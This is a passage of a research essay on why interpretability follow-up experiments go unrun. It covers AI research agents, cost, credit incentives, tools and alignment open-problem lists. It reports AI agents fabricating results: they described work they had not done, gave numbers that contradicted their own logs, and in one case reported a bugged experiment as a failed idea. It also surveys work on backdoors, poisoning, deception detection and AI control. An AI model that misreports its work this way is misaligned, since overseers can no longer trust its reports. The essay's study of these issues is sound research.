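Mechanist produced new results by extending published ones. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up another model's preferences from text it wrote, even when the text is unrelated to those preferences. Mechanist trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only its safe answers, and trained a "student" on those. The student chose unsafe options on 48.6% of questions with images, compared with 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher. Anyone repeating this would first have to determine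 which model was the teacher, because it is Qwen3.5-9B in the main text but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the appendix. In the standard experiment, teacher and student start from the same model.

The closest example of an agent working through a backlog is a small, informal one. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a post from March 2026, describes a researcher leaving Claude to improve SAEs on artificial data with 16,000 known features. Overnight, the SAEs' score for detecting the features rose from 0.88 to 0.95, and within another day it reached 0.97, matching a supervised probe. Two of the five improvements were already options in the researcher's code, and the researcher had hinted at one of them. Another came from a 2010 paper on sparse coding, which Claude found and adapted by itself. A commenter recalled that people were discussing such older algorithms in 2024, when the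 commenter's own team suggested a related use.

No published project seems to have given agents the future-work sections of interpretability papers and counted the results, though a company may have done this privately. Mechanist has the data to try it. Its database of about 13,000 papers and posts records the future directions stated in each, and the system uses the database when forming hypotheses. But Wang and colleagues don't trace their four case studies to specific unrun proposals.

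Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) came close to running the experiment that would answer this question, though outside interpretability. For *Into the Unknown*, they asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. Each follow-up had to be still unpublished and worth publishing if done well. The 15 proposals came from fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and each scientist also set the conditions a successful paper must meet. Nine agents then wrote a paper on every proposal, with the original code and data, internet access and no time limit.

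The agent produced a paper for every proposal, but none of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Most often they described work the agent hadn't done, or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The standard was strict, since missing a single item meant failure and a human-written paper might miss one too, but inventing work is a serious fault under any standard.

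Results in mathematics are more encouraging. One agent tried 353 open problems associated with Paul Erdős and solved nine, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Unlike an explanation of an attention head, though, a proof can be checked step by step.

### What agent-run experiments cost

The cost of an experiment depends heavily on what it must show. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a 2026 post, describes a much more expensive attempt than most of those above, in which agents tried to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers.

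| Task | Stated time or cost |
|---|---|
| Choose one SAE latent (Tan and colleagues) | At most 60 minutes |
| Train one SAE on artificial data (*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*) | About 20 minutes on one GPU |
| Properly test one change to an SAE on language models (same post) | Easily more than $1,000 of computing |
| Write one follow-up paper (Lee and colleagues) | 14.4 hours on average |
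| Investigate the questions of unpublished AI papers (*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*) | Six days and thousands of dollars |
| Evaluate one interpretability study by hand (Bai and colleagues) | 2.2 hours on average |
| Evaluate one with an agent (same paper) | Under 30 minutes for agent studies, about an hour for human ones |

In the SAE experiment, agents removed the work of writing and supervising the code, but computing still cost money. As Chenhao Tan put it, "Mechanistic interpretability is not free." Claude could try one idea after another on artificial data, but the researcher couldn't establish whether the improvements carried over to real language models. SAEBench scores were noisy, so each change needed several SAEs and repeated runs. The method adapted from the 2010 paper seemed to break on language models at its original setting, and at gentler settings its effect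 was hard to tell from noise.

### What stays scarce

Agents still struggle to choose the right experiment. In the project with two unpublished papers, the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. In the SAE project, Claude instead kept building on the first ideas that worked until the researcher pushed it towards others. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which reports the rejected attempts, lists several other research systems that improve a fixed score, such as training loss, but few interpretability follow-ups have such a score.

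Skilled people have to spend time checking the agents' work. One of Claude's experiments tested nothing because of a bug, and Claude reported that the idea didn't work. If the researcher hadn't noticed, a promising proposal would have been recorded as a failure, which is arguably worse than leaving it unrun. After the two rejected papers, the research team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. Agents also try so many variations that some will score well by luck, as a commenter on the SAE post warned. A separate test set helps catch these, but someone has to build it.

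An agent can't inspect a model whose weights it doesn't have. In its study of how models keep track of other people's beliefs, Mechanist located the responsible attention heads in open models of up to 7 billion parameters, but it could test GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only by asking them questions. GPT-5.4 correctly reported what a mistaken person believed only 49% of the time, and an outsider's agent can't find out which heads are responsible. Having the weights may not be enough either, because according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, current tools for reading a model's internals give agents no clear advantage over studying its behaviour.

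Readers' time is limited too. Bai and colleagues note that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. Evaluating 135 studies at 2.2 hours each would take one person more than seven weeks of full-time work. Barez proposes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that explanations be judged by whether they help an expert in the subject spot errors. That standard is sensible, but it also requires the expert's attention.

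### Will agents soon choose well too?

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers (2026)* argues that what agents do this month matters less than what they will be able to do in a year. Some of the evidence supports this. Haklay and colleagues used a 2025 model, and newer ones are much more capable. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which may have raised its score, but such a large difference suggests that fabrication isn't a fixed property of agents.

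Prime Intellect found a similar spread when it ran long tests of AI research agents, which had to train a small language model in fewer steps. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record, and Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%. Both did far better than most other models. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the company saw weaknesses in how the agents chose experiments and interpreted noisy results.

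Faster progress on tasks with a clear score doesn't show that agents will soon recognise which interpretability questions deserve an answer. But many of the follow-ups in earlier sections didn't require that judgment, because someone had already named the experiment. An agent would only need to run it honestly and recognise when it had failed, and the integrity results suggest that agents are getting better at this. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* asks readers to give agents a problem from their own field and publish what they asked, what they supplied and what came back. Doing this with a few hundred old interpretability proposals, and paying people to check the answers, would test whether cost explains why follow-ups go unrun far better than another replication of a famous circuit would.

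## Why some follow-ups are run: cost, tools, credit and scientific value

Researchers trained SAEs on large models within a year of the first good results, but took about five years to try saliency methods on random networks, an experiment that needs far less compute. The table compares the five cases on factors that might explain such differences. The SAE case has two rows because researchers ran one follow-up quickly and another more slowly. Nobody measured credit, so those entries are judgements about the paper each experiment would probably have produced.

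| Follow-up | Kind | Delay | Cost | Tools available | Likely credit | Change in beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove induction heads from larger models | Extension | 28 months | Low | Since 2022 | Modest if it confirmed the claim | Small in July 2024, large after the February 2025 comparison |
| Train SAEs on larger models | Extension | 8–10 months | High | Mostly inside companies | High | Moderate |
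| Compare SAEs with simple methods on practical tasks | Baseline | 11–17 months | Moderate | Public SAEs from August 2024 | Uncertain | Large |
| Apply saliency methods to random networks | Control | About five years | Very low | From the start | Low if the methods passed | Large, later qualified |
| Build circuits from neuron activations | Baseline | About two years | Low to moderate | Mostly since March 2024 | Low while SAEs were in favour | Large, still disputed |
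| Give AI agents a backlog of old proposals | Application | No published result found | High, mainly for checking | Since about 2025 | Unclear | Unknown |

Of the four factors, cost explains the least. Training SAEs on larger models was one of the most expensive follow-ups in the table but had the shortest delay, and the cheapest had the longest. Cost may still explain the last row, because that follow-up would require skilled people to check hundreds of answers.

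A lack of tools explains part of the SAE delay, because outsiders had few good SAEs to test until August 2024. It does not explain the saliency map case, and it explains only the last step of the neuron case, when closing the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs required a method from 2025.

Credit fits more of the rows. A larger SAE was a visible achievement even without a known use, whereas a control that the methods passed would hardly have been enough for a paper. But the credit column is also the easiest to fill in to suit the theory, because anyone can decide afterwards that a neglected experiment would have earned little credit.

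If researchers had chosen follow-ups by scientific value, the results that changed the most minds should have come first. In the table, they came later than the scaling of SAEs, which mostly confirmed what researchers had hoped. But researchers couldn't have known the outcomes in the last column in advance. In 2014, few people would have guessed that some saliency maps would look much the same for a trained network and a random one.

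We can't tell from five cases which of these explanations is right. People remember most of these cases because the results surprised someone, so experiments that would have confirmed the accepted view are missing. The possible causes also occur together. For example, the saliency control needed few resources and no new tool, and offered little credit, and no other case in the table differs from it in just one of these ways. Neel Nanda compiled the list of 200 problems, created TransformerLens and co-wrote several of the SAE comparisons, so one person's choices may explain several of the dates. Estimating how often each cause operates would take evidence from outside the five cases and a clearer idea of what a good choice would look like.

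### A simple model of the choice

The value of a follow-up to a field depends on whether anyone would act differently because of it:

net value = p × G − C

Here p is the chance that the result changes what people do, G is the gain if it does, and C is the time or money the experiment takes. In an invented example, a field is about to put years of work into a method. A control experiment that takes two researcher-months has a 20% chance of showing that the method doesn't work, which would save 100 researcher-months. The control's net value is 0.2 × 100 − 2, or 18 researcher-months. It would be worth running at any p above 2%.

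Delay lowers this value. If the field has already done three quarters of the work when the result arrives, the control can save only 25 months, and its net value falls to 3. An experiment can therefore lose most of its value even if nobody decides against running it.

The people who would benefit from the experiment may also have no reason to run it themselves, though each would like someone else to do it. Suppose the 100 months saved are spread over 50 researchers, at two months each. Each researcher's expected saving is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 months, which is less than the 2 months the experiment takes.

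Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher is rewarded only for publications and could spend the same two months on a new SAE design instead. The design has an 80% chance of becoming an ordinary paper. If the control overturns the method, the result is a paper worth two ordinary ones. If it confirms the method, there is a 10% chance of an ordinary paper.

| | Control experiment | New SAE design |
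|---|---|---|
| Value to the field, in researcher-months | 0.2 × 100 − 2 = 18 | 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1 |
| Expected credit, in ordinary papers | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.48 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

The researcher will choose the new design, although the control is worth 18 times as much to the field. The researcher would choose the control if overturning the method were worth more than 3.6 ordinary papers, or if journals and conferences accepted more than half of the confirmations. Nobody in the example is lazy or mistaken about the science. Whether the example resembles interpretability research depends on what experiments require and what researchers get for running them.

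### What tools changed

Free software has made many interpretability experiments easier. TransformerLens gives researchers access to the internals of more than 9,000 public models. SAELens is a library for training and studying SAEs, and the website Neuronpedia lets anyone look up what a latent responds to. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, spared outsiders the expense of training their own.

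Such tools reduce the code and hardware that an experiment needs. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value, which made the model give the opposite of its normal answer ("lie" instead of "truth"). This took six lines of standard code, but three with their library, NNsight. A setting that sends the same code to NDIF, a shared service where the model is already loaded, helps more, because the researcher doesn't need the hardware. Software was a bigger obstacle for work on circuits. According to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the software for finding, drawing and checking circuits was complex and scattered across several libraries. They replaced these with a single library.

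New tools have also led researchers back to old questions. Neurons that researchers could not interpret had blocked the original attempt to trace circuits through the image classifier InceptionV1, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes SAEs as an opportunity to return to it. Cammarata says his explanation for apparently polysemantic neurons first appeared in a "forgotten subsection" of a 2021 paper he worked on. He had not watched neurons grow during training at that time, but doing so has since become easier, and he returned to the idea about five years later.

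Some follow-ups are very fast when the tools and the question are ready. inneratom-ai published its test of neurons in 23 open models 18 days after Goodfire's technical paper, which had reported the measurement for one model. The group had public models, a procedure to copy and a specific number to compare with. Its follow-up was critical and came out as a blog post, so researchers sometimes run follow-ups without wanting to build on a result or expecting a conference paper.

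The effect of these releases on the amount of research is much harder to determine. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before. The timing is consistent with an effect from Gemma Scope, released in August 2024, and Neuronpedia, which made its code public in March 2025, but the paper attributes the growth to the spread of large language models, which made people want to understand them. Interpretability research was also growing before these releases. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) found 90 papers on interpretability and analysis at two language-processing conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023.

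These totals depend heavily on how one counts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, a large publication database, found only 24 papers. Many people who do this kind of work don't use the term, and broader searches brought in medical research that uses "mechanistic" in another sense.

Research also prompts new tools. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they built their new collection in response to a "surge" of work with SAEs. They are encouraged by the research that the first collection made possible, but don't estimate how much of it would have happened anyway. Neuronpedia's effect on research is similarly unclear. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists 12 updates between March 2025 and October 2026, several made with Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A July 2026 update added the Jacobian lens,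 which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons' outputs in tests published that November. They did this work at Anthropic, so they might have had the lens without the website.

Tools influence which questions researchers ask as well as how many they answer. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on what language models know about syntax. BERT accounted for 30% of the results, and four models accounted for 62%. Most research covered topics that existing software handles easily, especially in English, such as parts of speech and subject-verb agreement. Ellipsis and negation, which involve both grammar and meaning, got much less attention. Graichen and colleagues attribute BERT's popularity partly to its early release. A proposal that fits the standard models and software therefore has an advantage unrelated to its importance.

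### What researchers get credit for

The most detailed evidence on rewards comes from biomedical chemistry. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans analysed about 6.5 million abstracts in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013 preprint, published 2015). They treated two chemicals as related if both appeared in the same abstract, and sorted papers into three groups. A "repeat" paper contains only known relationships, a "new" paper has at least one new relationship between known chemicals, and a "jump" paper has at least one new chemical.

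| Type of paper | Mean citations | Success rate needed to match a repeat project that succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 80% |
| New | 11.00 | 61% |
| Jump | 12.90 | 52% |

The last column applies their reasoning to an invented success rate. They argue that, to maximize citations, a scientist should choose a new project only if it is at least 76% as likely to succeed as a repeat one, and a jump only if it is at least 65% as likely. They think real success rates are probably below these thresholds, which would make repeating the best choice, but this is an assumption because failed projects leave no abstracts.

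Scientists' behaviour fits the argument. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the relationships in the abstracts were repeats. Possible new relationships outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 at the start of that period and by 188 to 1 at the end, yet the mix of strategies hardly changed. Winners of 137 scientific prizes took more risks than other authors, which Foster and colleagues think suggests that some people take risks in the hope of recognition. Another explanation may be that failure does less harm to established scientists. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* gives the example of a young researcher who needs to publish often and therefore favours incremental experiments.

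These categories don't fit interpretability neatly. A control experiment re-examines a known relationship, so it would count as a "repeat", which is the safe choice in chemistry. A new SAE design might count as "new". In the invented example, the control was instead the risky choice. The study supports the idea that researchers weigh a paper's rewards against the chance of getting it published, but it doesn't show that they avoid controls.

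Boriceanu and colleagues suggest that later papers less often take up proposals to fix a limitation because such problems may be technically harder or "not immediately attractive as standalone contributions". Their data can't distinguish between these reasons.

Interpretability as a whole doesn't seem to lack credit. Mosbach and colleagues built a citation graph of 185,384 papers and surveyed 138 people in natural language processing. They defined interpretability and analysis broadly, as any work that seeks a deeper understanding of models. A randomly chosen 2023 paper of this kind had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen paper on machine translation. Among respondents who didn't work in the area, 60% said it gave them research ideas.

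Interpretability's influence on how people build models is less certain. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside the area, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability work. But of the outside papers that were highly influenced, more than a third proposed new methods. Potts (2025) notes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. Engineers can thus use a finding long before anyone has checked how far it holds in large models, which may make the check seem less urgent.

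It is less clear whether researchers get credit for testing interpretability methods. In the study by Mosbach and colleagues, evaluation was a main contribution of 32% of the 50 most-cited interpretability papers, and 26% proposed new methods. These figures suggest that new methods are not the only work that earns credit, but they are weak evidence about controls because "evaluation" here includes tests of language models, such as collections of sentences for measuring stereotypes. The study also leaves out machine-learning conferences and the forums where much mechanistic work appears. Of the respondents who answered a question about what was missing, one in ten mentioned the lack of agreed, reliable methods.

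A critical paper can also earn a kind of credit by changing what other researchers do. Graichen and colleagues found that probing studies of BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of probing. They think growing awareness of the method's limits may explain the decline. That can't be the whole explanation, because research on syntax in these models peaked in 2022 and researchers were already turning to another type of model.

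These studies make the invented example plausible, but they can't be used to estimate its numbers because none of them measures what an interpretability researcher gains from a replication or a negative result.

### What only laboratories can run

Some follow-ups are impossible for most people to run, whatever the reward. For example, outsiders can't remove a neuron or an attention head from a model whose weights are secret. testingthewaters regrets that outsiders have no idea whether Goodfire's methods apply to the laboratories' own models, whose designs aren't public.

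Public models can also be too large for most researchers to use. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over several machines. They recorded the largest public model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. They attribute this to engineering and infrastructure, since much better public models were available.

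They were also presenting a service meant to remove those barriers. Researchers have other reasons to use a small model: it is easier to analyze, and it may be the right choice for a question about how a mechanism works. The figure doesn't show what researchers would have studied with more computing power.

Training a full set of SAEs can take a lot of storage and computation. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. Tools that span several layers are especially demanding because, without special software, the computation grows with the square of the number of layers. Even Google released cross-layer transcoders, its most complex type, for only the two smallest of its five model sizes.

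Outsiders who use such a collection depend on what the laboratory chose to include. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team released the collection even though basic research on SAEs had become a lower priority for them. It includes some SAEs trained from different random starts, so anyone can now check which latents recur across them. Without these SAEs, the same check would have required a large training budget.

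But access explains few of the delays in the table. Public models were good enough for the induction-head test, the saliency control and the neuron circuits. Access matters more for experiments that are missing from such tables, because people seldom propose an experiment in detail when they have no hope of running it.

### When it makes sense to leave an experiment undone

Running every proposed follow-up would waste a lot of time. In the usable-security study, nearly half the proposals were too vague or too broad to carry out in a single follow-up, and many entries on Nanda's list had become pointless within two years. Other proposals were clear enough but had too little chance of changing anything. In the invented example, the control takes two researcher-months and breaks even at a 2% chance of overturning the method. If it took 20 researcher-months, it would need a 20% chance to break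 even.

Waiting can be sensible too. Suppose the control takes 20 months of work today, which cancels out its benefit, but would take only two once someone has written the right software. Researchers should then wait, provided they don't spend too many months on the doubtful method in the meantime. Something similar happened with induction heads, where the most informative test had to wait until researchers had described function-vector heads.

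Researchers who pursue tractable questions may also pursue important ones. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, traced three decades of discoveries about interactions between genes and between proteins in yeast, and found that scientists tended to study important subjects earlier. They also found that scientists preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation. Both habits can exist in the same field, but an outsider who sees only the neglected subjects will notice the preference for familiar ones.

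Critics of Evans and his colleagues' work on risk in science have made a similar point. In Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015), Evans blamed incentives for the caution of mature fields. Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, replied that the data were observational, so scientists might have chosen conservative experiments for good scientific reasons. The statistician John Ioannidis agreed that the incentives were poor, but said that synthesis and step-by-step progress may sometimes matter more than disruptive innovation. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found that scientists combine only a small share of known facts into new discoveries, but it leaves open why. It suggests that they may have too few resources or too little interest, or that many combinations may lead to negative results, and only this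 last reason would justify leaving the gaps.

Potts defends the way interpretability researchers choose their topics, which he calls "creative, chaotic". He has seen several dismissed subjects become central to AI, including neural networks, and worries about steering people away from something that turns out to matter. In the model's terms, nobody knows p or G well enough to rank every proposal, so it is safer if people follow different hunches. But Potts wants researchers to analyse problems that matter, instead of choosing only toy problems and hoping that others will find a use for the methods.

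This defence works well for expensive or speculative experiments but badly for a cheap control on a widely used method, where C is small and G is large. Even someone almost certain that saliency methods would pass had good reason to test them on a random network.

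## Open-problem lists in alignment compared with follow-ups in interpretability

Researchers suggested most of the experiments discussed so far as next steps after finishing a study. Researchers in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, also publish open-problem lists. In these lists, they survey a whole field, pick the questions they think matter most, and try to persuade others to work on them.

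A researcher who has just run an experiment knows the code, the data and roughly how long a variation would take, but tends to think of variations on the same method. Bricken and colleagues, for example, proposed larger and better SAEs but no comparison with simple methods. Someone surveying the field is more likely to notice a missing comparison, but may not know which experiment to run.

### Five lists and their readers

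*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three others, is the oldest of the five lists compared here. It explains five problems to machine-learning researchers, using a cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (side effects), or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it (reward hacking). It might need more human feedback than anyone has time to give (scalable oversight), try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or use habits learned in an office on a factory floor (distributional shift). The paper suggests approaches and experiments for each problem.

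Interpretability isn't one of the five, although Olah became one of its best-known researchers. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account based on conversations with him, puts auditing first among four ways interpretability could help. Developers could inspect a model before releasing it to check that it had learned the right thing.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) groups its problems into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and reducing hazards in how people deploy AI. *Unsolved ML Safety Problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), a summary of the paper, illustrates robustness with rare events that a self-driving car must handle, such as an ambulance in front of a green light. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both the 2021 list and the 2016 one, so agreement between the two lists doesn't count as independent opinion.

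*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024) is much more detailed, with 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions on subjects from in-context learning to regulation.

In February 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published a list of 21 research areas as part of a request for grant proposals. Open Philanthropy wrote the list to show applicants what sort of project it would fund.

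The fifth list, the review by Sharkey and colleagues, is the only one devoted to mechanistic interpretability. About 30 researchers from 18 organisations contributed, and Apollo Research combined their views on behalf of another funder, Schmidt Sciences. The review appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025. It covers problems with the field's methods, their application to particular goals, and the field's relation to society. The review states that it may not reflect the views of any individual author, so a problem's inclusion doesn't mean that every contributor thought it important.

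### Why the 2021 list left interpretability out

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left interpretability out of their list. In comments on the paper, Hendrycks explained that they had chosen specific problems over a broad call for interpretability because those problems were more tractable and neglected. Two of the chosen problems, making models honest and detecting hidden functions in models, are also goals of interpretability, and researchers could use it for either.

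In December 2025, after DeepMind's team had changed course, Hendrycks wrote more bluntly that he had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and had left it off the 2021 list for that reason. He may have remembered his reasons differently once events seemed to have proved him right, but the two explanations are compatible. In a 2022 sequel to the list, Hendrycks and a co-author gave transparency, a broader term for such work, the top rating for importance and the bottom rating for both neglectedness and tractability. The sequel notes that the area had a large community and tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US military's research agency, but had produced no solid results.

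The 2021 list omitted interpretability because of a judgement about where additional researchers would do the most good, so the omission does not imply that interpretability was already well understood.

The intended readers also influenced the list. Hendrycks wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety, and thought interesting problems and prestige would attract them better than philosophical arguments. The paper therefore avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and only hinted at risks to human survival. When Hendrycks collected feedback, well-informed researchers often called a problem unimportant when others called it critical. Hendrycks also thought the list would have been far more confused a year earlier, because researchers needed about a year to reorient after the language model GPT-3 came out.

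### Did the lists cause the research?

Later work on a listed problem doesn't show that the list caused it. The writers may have predicted what others would do anyway, or described work they were already planning. The table covers two problems from each list, chosen because later work on them is easy to identify.

| List | Problem | Later work | Evidence about the list's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* (2016) | Scalable oversight | A 2017 method for training agents from human comparisons | Amodei and Christiano co-wrote both |
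| *Concrete Problems* (2016) | Reward hacking | At least seven papers in a review of 2025, judging by their titles | Developers now meet the problem in their own models |
| *Unsolved Problems* (2021) | Honest models | Methods for detecting lies and deception | Steinhardt co-wrote the list and works on a closely related problem |
| *Unsolved Problems* (2021) | Hidden functions | Ways of planting and finding "trojans", functions that a secret trigger sets off | Research began about four years before the list |
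| *Foundational Challenges* (2024) | Explaining in-context learning | The comparison of attention heads by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) | It tested a claim from 2022 |
| *Foundational Challenges* (2024) | Poisoned training data | A 2025 study of how many poisoned samples an attack needs | Javier Rando co-wrote both |
| Open Philanthropy (2025) | Interpretability benchmarks | SAEBench, March 2025 | Too soon after the list to be a response |
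| Open Philanthropy (2025) | Removing knowledge from models | 18 papers and posts in the same review of 2025 | Research was under way, and several funders supported it |
| Sharkey and colleagues (2025) | Better ways to break networks into parts | *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) | Sharkey co-wrote both |
| Sharkey and colleagues (2025) | Monitoring models for dangerous reasoning | Probes for strategic deception, February 2025 | Came out within weeks, and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill co-wrote both |

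None of the ten cases is good evidence that a list caused the work. In five of them, someone who wrote the list also worked on the problem or a closely related one, so the list was partly an announcement of the writers' own work. This is less surprising for the newer lists, because 30 authors make up a fair share of a small field. Outsiders did nearly all the follow-ups in the language-processing count, but that count was generous and the ten cases here are hand-picked.

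A well-known list might still lead students to choose a topic by making it respectable, even if they never cite the list, and these cases can't show that effect. Hendrycks hoped for this kind of influence, but on a far larger scale than has occurred. Technical AI safety grew from roughly 300 full-time researchers in 2022 to 600 in 2025, still a tiny share of machine learning researchers. Counting academics who study robustness without calling it AI safety would raise the total, though probably not to a third of machine learning researchers.

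A list's effect is the difference between what people did and what they would have done without it. One way to measure this would be to withhold some problems at random. Suppose the editors have 100 good problems, print a random 50 and keep the rest private. After three years, researchers have published results on 20 of the printed problems and 15 of the withheld ones. The list then accounts for about five of the 20, and crediting it with all 20 would overstate its effect fourfold. None of the five lists had such a comparison group.

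The 2021 list allows a crude comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues left out interpretability, which grew anyway. They included automated moral philosophy, meaning AI systems that help people work out what they ought to value, and suggested intermediate steps. A year later, the sequel reported that nobody was working on it. Inclusion was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for attracting researchers. However, the two topics differ in many other ways, and they can't show how much the list helped the other topics on it.

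### How many people work on each direction

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is an annual survey of the field. For most research directions, it estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on it. It also lists papers and posts from the year ending in November 2025.

| Direction | Estimated FTEs | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 | 33 |
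| Safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests | 100+ | 6 |
| Sparse coding, including SAEs | 50–100 | 44 |
| Pragmatic interpretability, which starts from a safety task | 30–60 | 3 |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 | 17 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | 11 |
| Control (getting useful work from models that may be hostile) | 5–50 | 22 |
| Defence against poisoned data | 5–20 | 3 |
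| Heuristic explanations, a mathematical approach to predicting rare behaviour | 1–10 | 5 |

These estimates are rough. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and say they specialize in almost none of the directions. According to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, they used only public information and mostly captured work that was ready to write up as a paper. They asked 50 safety researchers to quickly check the parts they knew. Someone from AE Studio still reported, in a comment on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, three apparently invented titles in the section on its work. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced the titles, which have since been replaced, and didn't know how many other sections had the same problem.

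Adding up the estimates can count people more than once, because the same person can appear under several directions. The entries for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" list the same ten people and give the same estimate of 30–60. The ranges for all 14 interpretability directions sum to between 384 and 934 people, though the whole of technical AI safety had only about 600.

The number of papers in an area also does not track the number of people working on it. Safeguards has at least 100 FTEs but only six listed outputs, perhaps because companies build filters for their own products and have little need to publish. Pragmatic interpretability has three listed outputs, but some papers that fit its description are listed under other headings, such as deception detection.

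### Where priorities and effort differ

The 2022 sequel rates each problem from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability, which makes a comparison possible. The table pairs five of these problems with their closest directions in the 2025 review. The matches are approximate, especially the one for power.

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Closest direction in 2025 | Estimated FTEs |
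|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that avoid gaining needless power | 3 | 3 | 2 | Formal theory of how powerful systems behave | 1–10 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 |
| Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 | None | — |
| Trojans | 3 | 2 | 2 | Defence against poisoned data | 5–20 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 | Reverse engineering | 100–200 |

The problem with the lowest combined rating has the most researchers. Neglectedness describes the value of adding one more person, so this doesn't show that researchers ignored good advice. A problem can be worth the time of 100 researchers without being worth the time of another. It would be more worrying if neglected problems stayed neglected, and the results on this vary by problem. Hendrycks expected honest AI to attract more people because the idea was easy to promote to machine-learning researchers, and it did.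 Avoiding power had "just a handful" of researchers in 2022, and there may be few more now.

The importance ratings are little help in choosing between problems, because eight of the nine that the sequel lists under alignment, robustness and monitoring have the top rating. The problems differ almost entirely in the other two columns, whose ratings had to be guesses about what other people were doing and how fast they would progress.

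Effort also differs from stated priorities within interpretability. DeepMind's team made SAEs a lower priority in March 2025, yet Arb Research lists more work on sparse coding that year than on any other interpretability direction, partly because people began many of those papers in 2024. The 44 sparse coding outputs also include some of the strongest criticism of SAEs, such as the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, so a count of papers doesn't show whether researchers are enthusiastic about a method or doubt it.

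*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, argues that the field should get fewer resources. It gives two reasons. The first is that a leading model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything, including the unusual cases in which accidents tend to happen. The second is that saliency maps, neurons, circuits and SAEs each caused excitement that didn't last. The essay blames the field's popularity partly on the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them.

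The argument about size is strong against the goal of explaining a whole model, but weaker against auditing, where a researcher may need to find only one thing, such as a hidden goal. The record is also more mixed than the essay suggests. For example, the essay cites the failure of Guided Backpropagation on random networks, but not the later test that the method passed. Hendrycks also helped develop the alternative the essay recommends, which is to study patterns across many neurons at once.

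Employers' needs may explain the distribution of researchers better than any list of open problems does. The review's largest estimate is more than 500 FTEs for "iterative alignment", the repeated adjustment of models by the teams that prepare them for release. Companies need this work and safeguards to sell a product, while no company has a product that depends on automated moral philosophy.

### What lists and papers ask for

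Interpretability papers and alignment lists also differ in the work they propose. The table covers only the papers discussed in earlier sections, so we can't generalize from it to the whole field.

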